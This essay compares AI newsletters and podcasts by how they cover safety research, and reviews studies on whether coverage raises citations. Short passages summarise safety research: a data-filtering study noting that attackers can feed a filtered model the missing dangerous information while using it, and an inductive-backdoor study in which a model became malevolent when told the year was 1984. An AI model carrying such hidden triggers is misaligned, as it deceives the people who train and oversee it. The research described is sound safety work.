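Last Week in AI is a newsletter and podcast from Skynet Today, which Andrey Kurenkov founded and mainly runs. Its stated aim is "accessible and informed coverage" of AI news and trends, and it gives AI experts a place to write for a broader audience. Reletter also lists Daniel Bashir and Jacky Liang, who has a doctorate in robotics from Carnegie Mellon University, as writers. Subscribers get weekly summaries in text and audio, with occasional editorials.

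Kurenkov hosts Skynet Today's *Last Week in AI* podcast with Jeremie Harris. It had 283 episodes by spring 2026, with a median length of 53 minutes, which is close to the time it takes to read one of Mowshowitz's roundups in full. People can listen while doing something else, but they can't skim audio as easily as a table of contents.

The title of episode 244, which Skynet Today recorded on 8 May 2026, lists three subjects: OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 Instant, the model Grok 4.3, and the legal fight between OpenAI and Elon Musk. The titles of episodes 237 and 239, both from March, add seven more, including a lawsuit involving Anthropic and the end of OpenAI's video app Sora. None of the ten mentions safety or alignment. Titles highlight the biggest stories, so safety probably takes up more of the episodes than this suggests.

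Safety does appear inside the general items. The written summary of episode 244 covers GPT-5.5 Instant in 28 words. According to the summary, the model is ChatGPT's new default, made large gains on benchmarks, crossed the "high" threshold for cyber risk in OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, and had mixed results on biological safety. A safety reader gets two relevant facts in a few seconds, but no explanation of what they mean, including what a model at the "high" threshold can do and what OpenAI must do about it.

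In issue 181, by contrast, Mowshowitz gives Grok 4.6's score on an index of benchmarks and says he would be surprised if the model lived up to it. He quotes Musk's promise that the next version would be significantly better, and mocks how often he has heard this. Then he reproduces the safety information SpaceX supplied and adds, "No, seriously. That's it." The information consists of three sentences of general assurances about improved safeguards and wide testing.

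The neutral summary can report a safety result only if the company has published one. Mowshowitz can focus on the lack of results, which may be the most important fact about the release for someone who follows AI safety. His version is also more demanding, because readers need to know what a company would normally disclose and have to separate the evidence from the sarcasm. Readers who distrust his judgment could still use the quotation to see for themselves how little SpaceX said.

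The podcast is less neutral than its written summaries. In *#174*, a 2024 episode, Kurenkov mentioned listener comments on the hosts "not holding back on AI safety" and was glad that most people didn't seem to mind. People who follow AI safety but read only the summaries may therefore miss the hosts' opinions on the news.

Last Week in AI is useful to readers interested in AI safety mainly for context: which models people are using, which companies are in court, and what the technology can now do. It is a poor way to follow alignment research, and the AI Safety Newsletter is a more direct source of safety news. Mowshowitz covers both the context and the arguments about safety, but his posts take much longer to read in full.

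### Errors and late news

There is little evidence on how often either roundup gets things wrong. Mowshowitz corrects himself in later posts, so anyone who reads only the original post misses the correction. In late 2025 he apologized for saying that OpenAI's $500 billion valuation left out the share held by its nonprofit. In issue 170 he withdrew his reading of Pope Leo's encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, as a call for laws and regulation. He now believed that the Pope was asking individuals to choose to behave better.

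Kurenkov apologized in the notes to episode 239 for "pretty out of date news", because he had been traveling and uploaded the recording late.

The closest figure to an error rate comes from a different roundup. *Links For February 2026* (2026), on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, warns that Alexander hasn't checked every link, and that commenters find evidence against two or three of them in an average post. He corrects these as he sees them. The real number is probably higher, since this one includes only the errors that commenters notice. It also can't be applied to Mowshowitz or Last Week in AI, because they choose and check their items differently.

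## What coverage does to a field's attention

Two people who follow AI safety closely can know quite different things about the same study, depending on where they read about it. This matters most if coverage also changes which studies researchers open, remember and build on.

### One study in three newsletters

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make open-weight language models, which anyone can download and train further, safer by removing dangerous text from the training data so that the models wouldn't learn it. The research lab EleutherAI explains in a blog post about the work, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, that the usual safeguards are a poor fit for these models. Those safeguards teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, or filter what users type, but the model still has the dangerous knowledge. At best, they work when people can only reach the model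 through an interface that its developer monitors.

The ML Safety Newsletter has an item of roughly 300 words on this study and a similar one by Anthropic. Its takeaway is that simple filters reduce hazardous abilities while maintaining performance, and the rest of the item gives the evidence. The researchers attacked small models, with 6.9 billion parameters, by training them further on harmful material, and measured their dangerous knowledge throughout. The filtered model kept its average score on four general tests and resisted the attacks much better. As with the item on Activation Oracles, the prose doesn't include the size of the difference.

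The takeaway doesn't mention the most important limit, which is in the item's last sentence. Even if developers combine filtering with other safeguards, an attacker can still get dangerous help by giving the model the missing information while using it. This gap is serious now that many models can search the web.

Fortune's newsletter Eye on AI, which has a lead story and several shorter items, led with the study in August 2025. In *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, Goldman (2025) asks whether preventing this could be as simple as never teaching a model how, then introduces Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, who had long been curious about the question. People with no technical background can understand the idea in seconds and will probably remember it. But the headline's advice, "Don't teach it how", sounds like a complete solution, and someone who read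 only the headline wouldn't know that an attacker can supply the information later. The list of contents at the top describes the study only as "teaching Deep Ignorance", which readers who haven't heard of it won't understand.

AI Safety at the Frontier mentions what is almost certainly the same study in half a sentence. In the January 2026 issue, Gasteiger covers newer research on filtering individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents. The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In their largest models, token filtering multiplied the computing power needed to learn medicine by about 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. Gasteiger then says that a capable model might still pick up the filtered material from examples in its input, a concern similar to a limitation found in "the EleutherAI paper".

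So his subscribers read about the earlier study's weakness but not its main result. Those who already knew the study found out where the research had gone next, which they couldn't have learned from the ML Safety Newsletter item. Newcomers would have trouble telling from those three words which paper he meant.

Mowshowitz treats research differently again. In *AI 147 Flash Forward*, his December 2025 roundup, he quotes Alex Imas on an experiment in which AI agents bargained for people who had written their instructions. The results varied more than when people bargained for themselves, and women got better deals than men. Mowshowitz objects that the researchers asked who wrote the instructions but not what was in them. He works out that a buyer's best instruction was probably to offer $18,001 and refuse to budge. Readers get the finding in a researcher's own words and a reason to doubt that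 they can learn much about AI from it. Mowshowitz warns them at the start that they might want to skip the section for that reason.

### A newspaper strike

The sociologist David Phillips studied whether newspaper coverage changes what scientists cite. He compared articles from the 1979 *New England Journal of Medicine* that the *New York Times* had covered with articles of the same category, from the same issues, that it hadn't. The covered articles received 73% more citations in the first year and significantly more in each of the following nine years, according to the University of California, San Diego, where he worked (UCSD 1991).

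The *Times* may simply have chosen articles that scientists were going to cite anyway. Phillips used a strike to test this. For about three months in 1978, the newspaper's staff still produced a reduced edition for the record but sold no copies to the public, so they were choosing medical articles that hardly anyone could read about. If good choices explained the extra citations, the articles chosen during the strike should have received them too. Phillips concluded that the results ruled this explanation out.

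This is a clever comparison because articles were still chosen during the strike but weren't publicized. However, UCSD gives no figures for that period, and three months of one weekly journal can't include many chosen articles, so chance could hide a moderate advantage. The 73% comes from the ordinary comparison for 1979 and could partly reflect the choice of better articles.

### First place on a list

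A larger test of the same question comes from arXiv, a public website where physicists post papers, usually before a journal publishes them. Each weekday, subscribers receive a list of new papers with full abstracts, in roughly the order they arrived. In the early 2000s the astrophysics list had about 30 entries a day, and readers could see only the first two without scrolling. After the day a paper was listed, the site no longer showed the paper's position in the list.

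Haque and Ginsparg (2009) studied 23,165 astrophysics papers from 2002 to 2004 and counted their citations in August 2008. They also studied about 22,000 papers in two areas of high energy physics. Papers at the top of the daily listing were cited much more, but some authors had aimed for the top by submitting just after the daily deadline, and these authors were good judges of their own work. In astrophysics, papers submitted in the first ten minutes had a median of 20 citations, compared with 9 for papers submitted more than half an hour after the deadline.

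To separate quality from visibility, Haque and Ginsparg looked at papers that reached the top by accident, for example because few others had come in early that day. The table shows how much higher the medians were for papers in first place than for papers further down.

| Field | Citations, all first-place papers | Citations, accidental first place | Downloads, all first-place papers | Downloads, accidental first place |
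|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% | 44% | 82% | 53% |
| High energy physics, theory | 50% | 38% | 61% | 44% |
| High energy physics, phenomenology | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |

In astrophysics, about half of the citation advantage remained when authors hadn't aimed for the top of the list, and in the other two fields about three quarters remained. The exact figures for first place are uncertain because only 147 astrophysics papers landed there by accident. Comparing larger groups is safer. Papers that landed in the top three places by accident had a median of 12 citations, compared with 9 for papers in places 10 to 40. The difference is modest, but it's surprising that one day's list had any measurable effect years later.

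The middle of a list may be the worst place. Haque and Ginsparg (2010), in *Last but not Least*, found that high energy physics papers near the end of a list also gained readers and citations, almost as many as those near the top. Mowshowitz usually puts alignment near the end of his roundups, which could be better than the middle if his readers behaved like physicists. But the physics lists averaged 13 to 16 abstracts, and far fewer people probably reach the end of a 15,000-word post.

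### Papers shared on Twitter

In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, two Twitter accounts that regularly share new machine learning papers with a large audience. They matched each shared paper with another from the same year and venue, on a similar topic and by authors of similar standing, which gave 6,890 pairs for AK and 955 for Komatsuzaki. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

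AK's account is closer to a roundup. It shared 9,171 papers in under five years, at least five a day on average, while Komatsuzaki's shared 1,273. A recommendation may count for more when it is rarer, but there are other possible explanations. Komatsuzaki may just be better at spotting papers that will do well, and AK also shared 65% of Komatsuzaki's papers, so many of them had two recommendations.

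Matched comparisons like this can't account for everything a curator sees in a paper, because the researchers can match only on what is in a database. Two papers from the same conference, on the same topic and by equally well-known authors can still differ in how new the idea is, how striking the demonstration is, or whether people are already talking about them. Any of these differences could lead a curator to share a paper and other researchers to cite it, even if the tweet had no effect.

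Weissburg and colleagues checked for this using peer reviewers' scores. In the 939 pairs that had scores, shared papers didn't score significantly better than their matches. This helps, but those are only 13% of all the pairs, and reviewers don't necessarily reward the qualities that make a paper popular.

They also used the review scores to correct their estimate. Before the correction, sharing raised a paper's chance of being in the top half for citations by about 19 percentage points, and its chance of being in the top tenth by about 9. A tweet shouldn't change a review score, so any advantage in scores should come from the paper's quality. They therefore took how much more likely shared papers were to have high review scores and subtracted it from the citation advantage. The effects became smaller but remained statistically significant.

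The correction works only if hidden qualities raise the chances of a high review score and of many citations by the same amount. A flashy demo that impresses Twitter users but not reviewers would violate this assumption, and the extra citations would look like an effect of the tweet. The results are consistent with sharing having a real effect, but they don't show how much of the gap it explains.

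Weissburg and colleagues also found that between 2018 and 2021 both accounts mostly shared papers with US affiliations, even as the US share of papers on public repositories fell slightly. They warn that the affiliation data overrepresent the US, so the real skew may be smaller. They also worry that relying on a few curators could narrow the range of research people see.

### When chance decides what gets promoted

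A randomized trial avoids the problem of curators choosing papers that would have been cited anyway, because the curator doesn't choose. Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, ran one with eleven of their own Twitter accounts, which averaged about 15,000 followers. For each tweet, they randomly picked five recent articles from the same life science journal, tweeted one and kept the other four as controls, for a total of 110 tweeted articles and 440 controls. Each tweet had a short summary, a picture and a link, much like an entry in a roundup.

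The tweets increased downloads. In the five journals with download data, tweeted articles had 3.9 times as many downloads as the controls on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times as many the next day. Three years later, the tweeted articles had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, but neither difference was statistically significant.

A small benefit is still possible. Branch and colleagues calculated that they would have needed at least 330 tweeted articles to reliably detect a 12% increase, and at least 770 to detect a 7% increase. An ordinary tweet in these fields seems unlikely to have an effect as large as the gaps in the machine learning study, though AK and Komatsuzaki have much larger followings and machine learning researchers use Twitter more.

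Smaller trials also found little effect. In *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* (2024), a journal posted once about each of 89 randomly chosen articles and did not post about 88 others. After two years, the promoted articles had slightly fewer citations and about the same number of downloads, and neither difference was significant. In *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, a trial of 162 articles, promotion raised a score for online attention but not the number of people who saved the articles in the reference manager Mendeley.

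More intensive promotion may have a larger effect on citations. Branch and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which a journal promoted 24 papers through press releases, graphics, blogs, Reddit and Wikipedia. Citations rose by 11% to 19%, depending on the database, and only the larger increases were statistically significant.

The arXiv effect was much larger than any of these, even though a paper's position on a list seems a weaker recommendation than a tweet about it. This is probably because the daily list was the main way to find new papers in these fields of physics, so most people who might cite a paper saw the same list, while a scientist's tweet reached a mixed audience. Branch and colleagues' tweets led to an average of 18 clicks, and they note that accounts with over 10,000 followers typically have as many followers from the general public as from science.

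### What one reader does

Citations leave out most of what subscribers do with a newsletter, so their own accounts are useful. One Effective Altruism Forum user who follows AI closely says they check a few sources on most days, including Twitter, podcasts and private chat groups, and lists Mowshowitz and CAIS as weekly newsletters. They put anything they want to study into a reading inbox and read about a fifth of it.

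This person very rarely misses a big story, but guesses that they miss several things a week they would really like to know about. They also hear about many things they don't need. Their newsletters go into a separate folder, which is so full that they don't reliably read even the ones they consider fairly essential. They check AI News, a roundup, almost daily, but usually stop at the end of the Twitter section.

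This is only one person's account, and someone who writes about their reading habits is probably more organized than most. Still, it suggests that big stories reach a keen reader by so many routes that one more roundup adds little. Such a reader misses smaller items that suit their particular interests, which an editor writing for thousands of people can't know. A longer list would include more of these items but also more that the reader doesn't need, and it would go into a folder that is already too full.

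In 2022, Shah asked his subscribers to fill in a larger survey, which he said an outside collaborator was running with the Centre for Effective Altruism to find out which resources people found most useful for learning about alignment or keeping track of it. Like Shah's own survey a year earlier, it relied on what people think helps them. Recruiting through a newsletter also tends to bring in people who like that newsletter, unless enough of the responses come from elsewhere. And readers can't report papers they never heard of, which matter most for identifying gaps in coverage.

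### How much applies to safety newsletters

The effect of order probably does apply to newsletters. Subscribers to any long email run out of time, and some stop partway through AI News, as many physicists seem to have done with their reading. Fewer people will probably read about a topic if an editor puts it halfway down every week, however good the items are.

The size of any effect on researchers should depend on how many of them read the same newsletter. Shah believed that nearly everyone in the field read his, which would make it more like the arXiv list than a scientist's Twitter account. CAIS's AI Safety Newsletter has a broader audience, so a mention there could inform many people without having much effect on what researchers read. Mowshowitz would add that those people may pass the information on to researchers, but the trials give little support for a large indirect effect. After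 three years, the promoted articles in Branch and colleagues' trial had about twice as many tweets as the controls, but not significantly more citations.

Citation figures are harder to apply to safety research because much of it appears as forum posts and company reports, which citation databases cover poorly, and a policy adviser who acts on a paper may never cite anything. Downloads are as doubtful a measure for the depth format as Shah's click rates were.

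Citations and downloads don't show whether anybody understood the work. For example, the ML Safety Newsletter's takeaway from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, a paper by researchers at Truthful AI, is that harmless-looking training data can give a model hidden harmful behavior. Someone could cite the paper after reading only that. The full item describes how the researchers trained a model on details about the kindly robot that Arnold Schwarzenegger plays in the *Terminator* sequels. In the first film, from 1984, he plays a killer robot. When the researchers told the model that the year was 1984, it became openly malevolent, even though nothing in its training data had mentioned the evil version.

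The item also gives the researchers' hypothesis that models favor whichever rule is simplest or most natural. A reader who understands this can see why checking each training example for harmful content wouldn't be enough. A citation from this reader would count the same as one from the reader who saw only the takeaway.

None of these studies compared long and short coverage of similar work, which is the comparison an editor needs to choose between the two formats. An editor could test this by pairing equally good papers and randomly choosing which one in each pair gets an explanation and which gets only a link. Measuring the result by citations would be slow. At three papers an issue, the ML Safety Newsletter would need 110 issues to reach even the 330 papers in Branch and colleagues' lower estimate, and it has published 18 since 2021. Asking subscribers a month later what they remember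 about each paper would be much faster, and would also test whether they understood it.
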